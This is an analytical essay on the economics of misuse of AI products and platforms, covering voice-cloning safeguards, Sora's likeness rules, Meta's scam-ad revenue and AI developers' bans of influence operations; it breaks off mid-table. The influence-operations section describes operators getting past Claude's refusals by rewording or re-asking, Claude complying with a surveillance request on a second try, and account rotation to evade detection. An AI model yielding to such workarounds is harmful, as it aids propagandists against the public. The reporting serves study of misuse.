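Automated moderation is more promising for ordinary people. ElevenLabs says its systems scan what users generate and block violations or send them to human reviewers. A bail scam has a recognisable script, whoever's voice is used. But scammers can reword a script, and moderation may block legitimate uses, such as a novelist generating a kidnapper's phone call for a story. Hassan's letter of April 2026 asked ElevenLabs whether it flags phrases common in scams, how many users it has banned for fraud, and how often its no-go block succeeds. The answers would be much more useful for judging its safeguards than a list of them.

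The nearest thing to a retest covers only Speechify. UCLA law students tried the product for the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) and found that it still relied on a checkbox, sixteen months after Consumer Reports had criticised it. Speechify also asked users to read a set script aloud, but it did not check that they had, and they could skip this step by uploading a file. The voice sample could be as short as five seconds.

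The students then gave the product scripts from known scams. The voices read a demand for an unpaid delivery fee, a boss's request for gift cards, a threat from the tax authorities and a frightened grandchild's plea for $5,000 in bail. The students also cloned Biden's voice from a speech and had the clone repeat the New Hampshire robocall. The complaint comes from a campaign group that wants an investigation, but anybody could repeat these simple tests.

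Speechify's cheapest plan with cloning cost $19 a month, billed upfront at $228 for the year, compared with the $5,000 in the bail script.

Regulators have been slow to act against the toolmakers. More than 75,000 people petitioned the Federal Trade Commission to act, according to Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*, and the Speechify complaint went to the Commission and to state attorneys general. In June 2026 the Commission said it had brought a dozen cases under its 2024 rule against impersonating businesses and government, and had obtained over $70 million for consumers. None of the cases it named was against a voice-cloning company.

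### Did the restrictions cost ElevenLabs business?

If they did, it is hard to see in the company's growth. The table below shows annual recurring revenue, which is what current subscriptions and contracts would bring in over a year.

| Date | Restriction or criticism | Size of ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | End of free cloning | $2 million raised |
| Early 2024 | Biden robocall, then no-go voices | Valued at $1 billion |
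| October 2024 | – | About $90 million in annual recurring revenue |
| Early 2025 | Consumer Reports test | Valued at $3.3 billion |
| End of 2025 | – | $350 million in annual recurring revenue |
| February 2026 | – | Valued at $11 billion |
| Spring 2026 | Hassan's letter | Over $500 million in annual recurring revenue |

The October 2024 figure is an outside estimate from Asplund's *ElevenLabs at $90M ARR*, which put growth over the previous year at 260%. Most of that year came after the robocall. The later revenue figures are the company's own, reported in Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs, creator of Suno rival ElevenMusic, tops $500M in annual revenue*.

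This doesn't show that developers can restrict misuse without losing business, because nobody knows how fast ElevenLabs would have grown otherwise, and its restrictions were mild. The first required users to pay, and the second removed a few hundred voices that hardly any honest customer had permission to use, though it presumably also blocked some satire. Much of the growth has come from businesses, whose spending tripled in a year according to AlgeriaTech's *The $500 Million Bet on Enterprise Voice*. A company that wants an automated voice for customer support doesn't need to clone a politician's voice.

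Scammers' subscriptions would make up a tiny share of these totals. If 10,000 scammers each paid $5 a month, they would bring in $600,000 a year, or about 0.1% of the company's annualized revenue in May 2026. If a real consent check on the cheap clones drove away enough honest customers to reduce revenue by 2%, the company would lose $10 million a year. The check might also shut out someone who has lost her voice to illness and has only old recordings of it. The number of scammers and the 2% loss are guesses, but they suggest why a company would block famous voices long before it checked everyone's consent.

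### How much do impersonation scams cost?

The Federal Trade Commission received more than a million reports of imposter scams in 2025. Reported losses rose by nearly 20% to $3.5 billion, according to the FTC (2026). People posing as businesses took nearly $1 billion and people posing as government officials took about $920 million, the FTC said in June. The $3.5 billion covers every method, including some that don't need a cloned voice, such as text messages about unpaid road tolls.

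The best official figures on crime involving AI come from the FBI, which began labelling complaints as AI-related in 2025. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of all the losses people reported to its internet crime centre.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
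| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (fake payment instructions) | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and confidence scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| All internet crime | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

Investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related losses. "Distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a frightened relative, account for just over $5 million. If one company's product had been used in every such call, repaying the victims in full would have cost about 1% of ElevenLabs' annual revenue in May 2026.

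None of these shares reliably measures how much fraud depends on AI. The label is based on what victims put in their complaints, and the FBI says many of them don't realise how far AI was involved. Victims don't suspect a good clone, so the most effective scams are the least likely to get the label. The shares can also overstate AI's role. A complaint may mention AI because the fraudster promised profits from an AI trading program, and someone who lost money to a cloned voice might also have believed a good human mimic. The label also covers chatbots, fake videos and voices without separating them, and it doesn't identify the product used.

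Forecasts are no better a guide. Hassan's letter cites a prediction by Deloitte, a consultancy, that generative AI could enable up to $40 billion of fraud a year in the United States by 2027. That is nearly twice the total losses reported to the FBI in 2025, and 45 times the losses the FBI labelled as AI-related. Unreported and unrecognised fraud could explain part of the gap, but it would have to be enormous to explain all of it.

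A developer deciding whether to pay for a consent check therefore can't tell how much harm its product does, and neither can a court or a regulator. Sora users, by contrast, posted their videos where everyone could see which company's model had produced them.

### Sora's change of rules

OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 in the autumn of 2025, along with an app for sharing the videos. Users quickly made realistic clips of people and of characters from films and television. According to The Decoder, the app at first let them freely use studios' characters and well-known actors' likenesses, but OpenAI backed down within days.

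OpenAI gives a somewhat different account, saying it had always required a living person's agreement before anyone could use their voice or likeness, and that the clips made of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent were unintentional. Both accounts may be right if OpenAI had lax rules for characters and strict but badly enforced rules for people.

Cranston took his complaint to his union, SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October, OpenAI issued a joint statement with him, the union, two large talent agencies and the agencies' trade association. In it, OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). NPR (2025) reported that OpenAI also promised to block well-known characters from the public feed and take down existing clips that broke the new policy.

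At first, this right to refuse did not cover the dead. OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that October after his daughter Bernice King objected to how users were showing him, according to Fortune (2025). The company said there were free speech interests in depicting historical figures but agreed with his estate to strengthen its safeguards. Historical figures without an active estate have nobody to refuse on their behalf.

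The restrictions initially looked good for business. Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for AI video and invest $1 billion in OpenAI, which it would have had less reason to do if users could generate the characters for free. But OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing the Sora app. The Disney deal ended too, before any money had changed hands, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).

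The new rules may have contributed to the app's failure, but the timing also fits two other explanations. Sora had reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, and by January its downloads had fallen 45%. Some users had surely come for the famous faces and cartoon characters. But apps that become popular overnight often fade once the novelty goes, and OpenAI said it was closing this one to concentrate on robotics and AI agents (City AM's *OpenAI shuts Sora and drops Disney deal in AI reset*). Whatever the cause, OpenAI accepted the restrictions while the app was still new and growing, when it had most to lose from them.

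### Does it help to have a lawyer?

Studios and stars got changes from OpenAI in days or weeks. Speechify's consent check was still just a tick box more than a year after Consumer Reports publicised the problem, and families who lose money to cloned voices have won nothing comparable. This is roughly what we would expect if developers respond to how much victims can hurt them. Unlike a defrauded pensioner, a studio can sue over its characters and can offer the licences and investment that OpenAI wanted.

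Legal threats can't be the whole explanation, though. ElevenLabs ended free cloning within three days of the 4chan clips, apparently because of bad publicity alone, and it blocked Biden's voice within weeks although he was not threatening to sue. In both cases the public knew that ElevenLabs' tool was involved, and the company gave up little by acting.

Even a victim who can afford to sue has to know which tool was used. Hassan's letter mentions a bank manager in Hong Kong who authorised $35 million in transfers in 2020 after a caller used a cloned voice to impersonate a client. A bank can afford good lawyers, but the letter doesn't name a developer they could sue. Hassan also asks ElevenLabs whether the police can check if a recording came from its products. Such a check wouldn't help most victims, because few people record a phone call from someone they think is a relative.

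Famous people are also easier to protect. A company can put a few hundred voices on a list, whereas protecting everyone means checking every clone. Sora is a partial exception because its consent rule nominally covered all living people. The safeguards that Cranston's complaint helped to strengthen may also have protected people outside his union. Adding an actor to ElevenLabs' no-go list, however, protects only that actor.

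## Meta's income from fraudulent advertisers

A company that sells voice clones may have little idea how much of its income comes from scammers, but Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has estimated how much of its own does. Reuters saw internal documents containing the estimates and described them in late-2025 articles, which The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints. The documents also estimate what it would cost to get rid of harmful customers.

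Meta's paying customers are advertisers rather than buyers of access to a model, and the fraudulent ones mostly cheat Meta's own users. Like the women pictured on X, these users can close their accounts, so Meta has some reason to protect them.

Many scam ads use AI-generated faces and voices, often of famous people who seem to recommend an investment. Meta's own AI software can also improve an ad. When a Reuters reporter bought test ads asking whether people wanted a 10% weekly return, the software suggested ten new versions, with AI-generated people and lines such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?"

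### How much the fraudsters paid

In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and for banned goods and services such as illegal casinos and dubious medical products. About $7 billion a year came from "higher risk" scam ads, which show clear signs of fraud. Meta's platforms showed users an estimated 15 billion of these a day.

Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, said the documents gave "a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said the true share was lower but declined to give it. Stone also said Meta had made the estimate to check its planned spending on fighting fraud and other abuse, and that it then went ahead with that spending.

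A Meta representative later said that "real scams" might have made up 3–4% of revenue in 2024, according to The Media Leader. That is $5–7 billion, close to the internal figure for higher-risk ads, so the dispute is mainly about the other $9 billion.

Meta would lose less than either figure by banning these advertisers. Advertisers bid against each other for each slot, so when Meta removes a fraudster, the next-highest bidder gets the slot. If the fraudster would have paid $10 and a shoe shop pays $9, Meta loses $1.

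### Charging suspects more

Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. If the software was well calibrated, 94 of every 100 advertisers it rated as 94% likely to be frauds were frauds, and Meta would have let all 100 continue. Large customers got more leeway. A small advertiser could be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, while some "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500 strikes.

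Meta charged suspected fraudsters more to win an ad auction if they fell below its threshold for a ban. It called these higher prices "penalty bids". Like X's paywall for Grok, they can reduce misuse while making the remaining misuse more profitable for the company. If the penalty raises the price by 50% and fraudsters respond by buying 30% fewer ads, Meta earns 5% more from them than before. If they buy half as many, it earns 25% less.

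Stone said that penalty bids were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. But a higher price does little to deter customers who gain more from access than honest ones do, as in Hua and Spier's model. According to American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*, lawyers for British victims suing Meta put the victims' average loss at £63,000, enough for a fraudster to afford expensive ads.

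One of the suspects, Beijing Tengze Technology, was among Meta's 200 largest advertisers. Meta found that more than half of the company's ads broke the rules against deception and responded by charging it more. Meta says it later cut ties with the company. Reuters looked for the company's headquarters and found that the listed address did not exist.

### What it would cost to stop them

In the first half of 2025, Meta did not allow the team that vetted suspicious advertisers to cost it more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. A manager noted that this limit included revenue lost from honest ads blocked by mistake. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

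Some evidence supports Stone's account. Meta also planned to cut the share of revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, a drop almost 19 times as large as the limit. The limit and the planned cut are compatible only if other advertisers filled most of the empty ad slots, other teams made most of the cut, or the limit was not strict.

The documents and Stone's statements give a rough price for three ways of reducing scam ads:

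| Measure | Effect | Cost to Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every advertiser's identity | Up to 29% fewer scam ads in the countries tested | About $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue |
| Crackdown on Chinese advertisers in late 2024 | Banned ads fell from 19% to 9% of Meta's revenue from China | At most about $1.8 billion a year |
| Penalty bids | Fewer scam reports in tests | Slightly lower ad revenue in tests |

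The $1.8 billion is a calculation from Meta's Chinese sales in 2024, and it assumes that nobody else took the slots.

Meta did not keep up the Chinese crackdown. According to a document from late 2024, the company asked the team to pause after a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck" (chief executive Mark Zuckerberg). It then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 banned ads were back up to about 16% of Chinese revenue. Stone said that the team was always temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure but had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere. In May 2025, however, a staff member asked whether Meta would punish the large Chinese agencies behind many of the banned ads. A colleague said no because "the revenue impact is too high".

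Meta also decided against checking every advertiser's identity, though its staff thought they could introduce the checks in any country within six weeks. Stone said verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside other tools. Google, which also depends largely on advertising revenue, began moving to universal verification in 2020 and had checked more than 90% of its advertisers by 2025. So advertising incentives don't fully explain Meta's choice.

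### Fines compared with liability

Meta expected to be fined up to $1 billion over scam ads, but it earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that carried a "higher legal risk". According to a November 2024 document, this income almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators, and Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denied that this was company policy. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* describes Meta's private position as "bracing to pay a small fine".

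Another analysis estimated that Meta could lose up to $9.3 billion if Europe and Britain made it liable for its users' scam losses. That is more than it earned in a year from higher-risk scam ads worldwide. Meta could therefore still profit from these ads after paying the fines it expected, but probably not if it had to repay victims.

Taiwan required platforms to verify all advertisers and, according to Meta's staff, threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. The staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's total profit in Taiwan, and Meta rushed to comply. Taiwan's digital ministry says that investment scam ads fell by 96% and impersonation scam ads by 94%. The ministry had also introduced its own AI scanning and a reporting portal, so the drop can't be attributed to verification alone. In 2025 the ministry fined Meta only about $590,000, for four violations.

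When Meta blocked unverified advertisers in Taiwan, some of the harm moved to other countries. Meta's system showed their ads more often in those countries, and the company recovered much of the lost revenue there. Its staff wrote that verification would have to be worldwide to avoid relocating the fraud.

### Lawsuits and investigations since 2025

After the first article, two US senators asked the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025. California's Santa Clara County sued in May 2026, seeking a court order and money for consumers, according to The Next Web's *Santa Clara County sues Meta over scam ads on Facebook and Instagram*.

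Rhode Island became the first state to sue, on 22 October. It accuses Meta of helping scammers design their ads and target the people most likely to respond (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*). The state wants penalties, refunds for consumers, Meta's profits from the ads and a court-appointed monitor (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). Meta's profits from the ads should be easier to work out than Grok's gains from sexual images, since Meta has already estimated the revenue. Meta called the suit "unfounded" and said that the attorney general had refused to discuss its work against scams (Horwitz and Paul, 2026, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*).

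Private victims who sued Meta have had mixed results. In March 2026, a federal judge let investors in a penny-stock fraud proceed because they had plausibly alleged that the scammers used Meta's generative AI tools (Bloomberg Government's *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (2026)). In June, a California judge dismissed a proposed class action over AI tools and investment scams, ruling that federal securities law barred the state-law claims (Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*). Two more class actions, over losses of nearly $30 million, failed on the same ground soon afterwards, at least for now (Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*).

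On 3 December, the European Commission, the EU's executive, preliminarily found that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) criticises Meta's efforts to detect fake accounts and its tools for reporting scams. It also says that Meta failed to assess scammers' tactics properly, including AI-made impersonations of public figures. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (ABC News, 2026).

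The fine could reach 6% of worldwide turnover, or about $12 billion on 2025 revenue. PPC Land's *Meta faces 6% turnover fine* notes that past fines under the same law were much smaller, at €120 million for X and €200 million for the online marketplace Temu. Meta earns €200 million from higher-risk scam ads in less than two weeks. American courts may be a greater threat. In October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading consumers about data privacy. A similar penalty over scam ads would equal more than three years of Meta's income from higher-risk scam ads.

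### Did scam advertising fall?

In November 2025, Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that users' reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content that year. By late 2026, Meta reported that it had removed 159 million scam ads over the past year, along with 16 million accounts tied to scams.

The number of ads removed is a poor measure because it can rise when scammers submit more ads. User reports are a better measure, but people may stop reporting scams if nothing happens. In 2023, Meta's staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages.

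Britain's financial regulator found about 1,000 illegal financial ads on Meta's platforms in one week. When it repeated the review in December 2025, it again found that a few repeat offenders were responsible for most of the illegal ads. A person familiar with the regulator's work said it had seen no material difference in Meta's approach (The Star's *Meta vowed to stop illegal financial ads in Britain* (2026)). Meta denied ignoring the regulator's reports.

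Outsiders also struggle to measure scam advertising because they depend on Meta's public ad library. In Japan, Meta's staff repeatedly ran the searches they thought regulators were using and deleted the scam ads that came up. This removed real scams, as Stone pointed out, but it also made the library look cleaner than the ads users saw. Scam advertising has probably fallen somewhat worldwide, but nobody outside Meta can say by how much.

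The best reason to expect a further decline is that Meta is verifying more advertisers. PPC Land's *Meta deploys AI and law enforcement to fight scams* reports that verified advertisers brought in 55% of Meta's ad revenue in 2024 and 70% in 2025, and that Meta wants to reach 90% by the end of 2026.

### Would an AI developer face the same temptation?

Abusive customers probably bring in a much smaller share of an AI developer's revenue than fraudulent advertisers do of Meta's. No major AI developer appears to have published that share.

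Fraudsters pay Meta more to reach more people, so Meta's income grows with the fraud. A chatbot subscription costs the same whether a fraudster uses it to write to ten people or a thousand. Four fraudulent campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had been earning Meta $67 million a month. A developer would need more than three million abusive subscribers paying $20 a month to earn as much. Scammers who pay for each use of a model would spend more than $20 a month if they used it heavily, but generating a message still usually costs much less than buying an audience for it.

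The FBI counted $893 million of AI-related losses. Even if the criminals behind them had spent 1% of that money on ElevenLabs' voices, their spending would equal less than 2% of the company's annual revenue in 2026. The count is incomplete, but criminals' share of ElevenLabs' revenue would have to be several times higher to resemble fraudulent advertisers' share of Meta's. Small companies that sell mainly to abusers, such as makers of nudification apps, are an exception.

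False refusals are therefore likely to cost a large developer more than losing scammers as customers. Meta's 95% threshold may be more relevant to developers than its $16 billion, because a developer that wants to avoid false refusals could also ban only the most obvious abusers.

Developers may also feel less public pressure than Meta does. Meta's users see the scam ads, and some lose money. Even so, in 2022 Meta classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem and told staff to focus on fraudsters impersonating celebrities and major brands, partly because those scams might upset advertisers. If a business that buys a chatbot for customer service never hears about a fraud committed with the developer's model, it has little reason to switch to a competitor.

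The harm is also harder to see when scammers use a chatbot than when they advertise on Meta's platforms. Meta can inspect the ad, the advertiser's history and users' complaints, and some victims continue the conversation with the scammer on WhatsApp, which Meta owns. A chatbot developer may see only a request to translate a friendly message. The Federal Trade Commission can tell from victims' reports that Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram are the three social platforms where Americans lose the most to scams, but victims can rarely name the model that wrote the messages.

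A developer could investigate a sample of accounts and estimate how much it earns from abusers. But the lawsuits against Meta rely heavily on the company's own estimates, so a developer's lawyers might well advise against recording one.

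## Influence operations and the banning of accounts

OpenAI and Anthropic pay investigators to find and ban customers who run influence operations, and both companies publish detailed reports on these customers. An *influence operation* is a covert, organised attempt to sway public opinion with fake identities or disguised sources. Governments run some of these operations, and private firms run others for paying clients. The operators bring developers very little money and their victims almost never sue, so a developer that cared only about profit might ignore them.

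### What operators get from a model

Operators mostly use a model for office work that they would otherwise pay people to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its model Claude. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator had Claude turn pro-Russian talking points into radio scripts and social media posts. The operator also had it draft employment contracts that required loyalty to Russia and recommend which staff to fire. In Malaysia, a commercial platform used Claude to build software that ran about a thousand fake accounts on X and targeted voters in all 222 constituencies. Iranian state institutions used Claude to plan campaigns and to write in six languages, and hoped to expand to 20.

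One person in Bangladesh used a program to request batches of 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 descriptions of accompanying pictures from Claude. "No one knows the news is fake," the operator wrote. The output supported a party that had lost power in 2024.

Many of these requests look harmless on their own, since honest people also translate articles and write job descriptions. Claude refused some of the worst, such as naming real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, but the operator in the Central African Republic then attributed the material to anonymous sources. The Malaysian platform's operators responded to refusals by negotiating milder wording. Because a refusal stops only one request, developers rely more on closing accounts.

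### Why hardly anyone sues

Unlike a scam victim, who can name the sum she lost, someone who reads a false story about a politician usually loses nothing measurable, even if a million readers together change an election. To sue, a voter would have to show that the story changed the result, that the result hurt her, and that the developer was at fault.

A few victims suffer a more personal harm. Anthropic found operators spreading invented allegations about a Malaysian opposition politician, and others posing as an Iranian activist to the activist's contacts. The victims might have a claim against the operators if they could find them, but they would struggle to discover which model the operators had used.

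*Disinformation, Stochastic Harm, and Costly Effort* (Khan and Wright, 2021) models this problem for social networks. As in Hua and Spier's model, a company that pays for none of the harm does best by making no effort to prevent it. Fining the company the full amount of the damage after each harmful event, such as a riot, would correct this. Khan and Wright consider such a fine impractical because individuals commit the violence, the network can plausibly deny responsibility, and nobody can reliably estimate the damage in advance.

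A regulator could instead require a certain level of effort. But propagandists learn to get around any fixed standard, so meeting it takes less and less real effort over time. Khan and Wright prove that no fine for breaking a fixed standard, however large, makes the network do enough. A standard that tightens after each harmful event can work, because the network then makes extra effort to avoid the next tightening. It works fully only if the regulator overreacts by demanding more effort than would be ideal.

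The model fits AI developers in most respects, and they are even further from the harm than a social network, since someone else has to publish what their AI writes. But a network also loses advertising revenue when it limits a popular falsehood, whereas a developer earns nothing extra when a story written with its AI goes viral, so the developer has less reason to tolerate propagandists.

### How developers find the accounts

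Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes two layers of detection. Classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, check users' requests and Claude's answers. Other tools summarise large numbers of conversations so investigators can look for patterns. OpenAI also looks for patterns of behaviour rather than judging single exchanges, partly to avoid disrupting ordinary users.

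Investigators then compare what they see with public material. In the September 2026 report, Anthropic describes matching Claude's output word for word with a post by Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet. Operators sometimes reveal who they are. The Iranians hid their location with virtual private networks (VPNs) and foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly told Claude where they worked.

Two of Anthropic's nine cases began with outside tips, one from researchers who track the Russian mercenary force Wagner and the other from OpenAI. After banning an account, Anthropic builds detectors for the operator's habits and shares identifying details with other companies.

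A developer can see an influence operation while the people running it are still planning, whereas a social network usually sees only the posts. But Anthropic can't see what happens to the material after it leaves Claude, so it has to rely on public posts and other companies' data to find out whether anyone read it.

### The Russian and Iranian campaigns of October 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed two campaigns on 8 October 2026. In one, Russian operators controlled the Social Research Center, a supposed Latin American think tank led by an invented woman called Mia Clark. They mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. The center's local employees produced most of its research and apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

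The operators used ChatGPT for supporting tasks, including translation, editing, writing reports for their superiors and helping with campaigns, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026). They also used it for fake leaked documents and scripts for fake recordings. During protests in Bolivia in May, they released a recording in which a supposed water company employee said that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, which the government denied.

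The operators of the Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and offered editors articles under their names. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), OpenAI found nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, most of them small or medium-sized. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes or replies.

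OpenAI rates impact on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for material confined to one community on one platform, to 6. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4, while most campaigns it tracks get a 1 or 2. The Russian and Iranian campaigns are the first OpenAI has reported as high-impact. Much of the Russian rating is based on official denials, which show that officials were worried but are weaker evidence that the public believed the story.

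OpenAI banned the accounts. The Iranian articles it found date from July 2025 to October 2026, so the campaign had about 15 months to publish before OpenAI exposed it. OpenAI did not name the outlets, so their readers still don't know which articles to distrust. Neither campaign needed ChatGPT to continue. The Russians' local researchers could keep writing without it, and the invented journalists already had editors who accepted their work.

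### A commercial service with a hundred personas

The operator in Anthropic's 2025 report ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Each account had its own persona with a consistent political outlook. The operator used Claude to write the comments and to choose whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a given post, which is work that staff would normally do.

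The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but this number is a poor measure of influence because it counts the accounts they approached, including any that ignored them. None of their posts went viral, though the operator was not aiming for that. The personas promoted moderate political views over a long period, perhaps because an account that seems reasonable for months is more convincing than a strident one.

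Anthropic banned the operator. OpenAI later linked the service to "A2Z", a network it had disrupted in 2024. The operator may have switched to Claude after losing access to ChatGPT, or may have used both from the start.

### A French agency's 70 news sites

Anthropic traced the third campaign to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The campaign consisted of about 70 fake news sites, an X account for each, and more than 250 other accounts that commented on the stories. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, aimed mainly at readers in the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

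Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from real news, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. Anthropic concluded that the agency changed its political position to suit whoever was paying. The sites' coordination became apparent on 11 September 2025, when they published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

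Anthropic banned the account and the organisation behind it. It says it acted early, before the network could build a real audience, and most of the articles it found had drawn little response. But the network already had nearly 9,000 articles, so "early" is a generous description. The report covers bans from December 2025 onwards, so the network ran for at least eleven weeks after the September slip. Anthropic does not say what the agency did afterwards. The agency could keep the sites online without Claude and use any other capable model to rewrite news for them.

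### Where banned operators go

Several operators have returned or carried on elsewhere. The Russian operation "Stop News" came back to ChatGPT after OpenAI exposed it in October 2024, but it made far fewer images there and used other companies' tools to make videos with an AI newsreader. French officials also noticed that its use of AI images had "fallen drastically" after OpenAI and Meta published their reports. The ban and the publicity affected what the operators made but did not end the operation.

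Other evidence points the same way:

- OpenAI's tip about a Kenyan operator who kept returning to ChatGPT led Anthropic to find a similar operation on Claude.
- The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid limits and detection. Claude could not generate images, so the picture descriptions probably went to another company's model.
- The Philippine news site Philstar found that part of a Chinese network on X was still operating after OpenAI had banned its ChatGPT accounts.
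- Anthropic linked the operator in the Central African Republic to Politology, a successor to Wagner's propaganda arm. OpenAI found signs that the same organisation was behind the Latin American think tank, so it may have been using both companies' models.

Someone who already uses several companies' models loses little when one of them closes an account.

There is less evidence of a move to open-weight models. OpenAI describes a group of Chinese-speaking hackers who used ChatGPT to research how to automate phishing with DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download, but it could not confirm that they went ahead. This lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because developers can't see what an operator does with a model on his own computer, so their reports would miss anyone who had switched. Many operators would lose little quality by switching, since translation and short comments don't require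 the best model.

Bans still make an influence operation harder to run, even if they don't shut it down. A returning operator has to open new accounts, often through a VPN and a foreign phone number, and risks losing them in the middle of a campaign. Sharing details of the operation also makes it harder for the operator to move to another company, as the Kenyan case shows.

### Why developers bother

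Developers lose very little revenue by banning accounts used for influence operations. If each of the Bangladeshi operator's 29 accounts had been a $20-a-month subscription, Anthropic would have given up about $7,000 a year by closing them. An investigator on $150,000 a year earns that in under three weeks. Once a developer has found an operation, it has almost no financial reason to keep the accounts open, so its main decision is how much to spend on looking for operations.

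In Hua and Spier's model, that spending pays only if the harmful customers would otherwise cost the developer money. Companies rarely mention disinformation as a risk in their securities filings, so they probably don't expect it to cost them much. They must have other motives, probably including sincere concern about the harm. They also want to protect their reputations. A newspaper story about Russians using ChatGPT makes OpenAI look much better if OpenAI caught them. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that the October findings provided new information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia, which made the report useful to governments as well.

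The reports also serve the companies' political interests. OpenAI opens its October 2025 report by recalling its advice to the White House on AI policy and its case for "democratic AI". In June 2026, it publicised Chinese-origin accounts that had campaigned against American data centers, which OpenAI wants built, and spread false claims about a breach of ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI found no meaningful reach beyond the network itself, but called the campaign significant because it targeted "a foundation of US technological leadership".

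The reports are more than advertising. Anthropic's includes failures that an advertisement would leave out, such as a surveillance case in which Claude refused a Chinese operator's request and then complied when asked again. But a developer that benefits partly through publicity has the most reason to pursue operations that make a good story, such as one run by a foreign spy agency rather than by a marketing firm that writes fake comments for a local politician.

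### What the reports leave out

Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel ones and aren't typical. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of all kinds since February 2024. Neither company appears to have published an estimate of how many operations it misses or how many accounts it bans by mistake. A developer could roughly estimate how many operations it misses by having staff run mock operations on its product and counting how many its investigators catch.

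The reports do include campaigns by friendly governments. Anthropic linked one operation with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, an American partner, and OpenAI reported an Israeli operation in 2024, according to Michigan Public (2024). The reports also include domestic political work in Kenya, Bangladesh and Malaysia. None of the nine operations Anthropic reported originated in North America, although the French agency wrote for American readers.

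There are innocent explanations for that gap. Anthropic and OpenAI block access from Iran, and OpenAI blocks Russia too, so an operator there may be breaking the rules just by logging in. An American consultant who asks for 50 posts praising a senator may be doing legal campaign work, and the developer can't see whether the client will sign them. The Kenyan operator used the same method to advertise shops. Banning such customers carries a much higher risk of false refusals. It could also anger politicians who regulate the company, which gives the developer a self-interested reason not to pursue them.

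Some newer campaigns would escape account bans entirely, because they try to influence what chatbots tell other people, and their operators may not need an account with the developer they target. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes how a marketing firm working for the Israeli government set up a fake American think tank. It published more than 100 reports in little over a week, apparently so that search engines and AI assistants would pick them up. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in October outside researchers found fake local news sites with a similar purpose across 14 American states. Developers have a stronger commercial motive to stop these campaigns, because the people being misled are their own customers.

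### Measuring reach

Most of the industry uses the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published in 2020 and now applies as an investigator at OpenAI. Anthropic used it to rate eight of the nine influence operations it reported.

| Operation | Scale | Rating |
|---|---|---|
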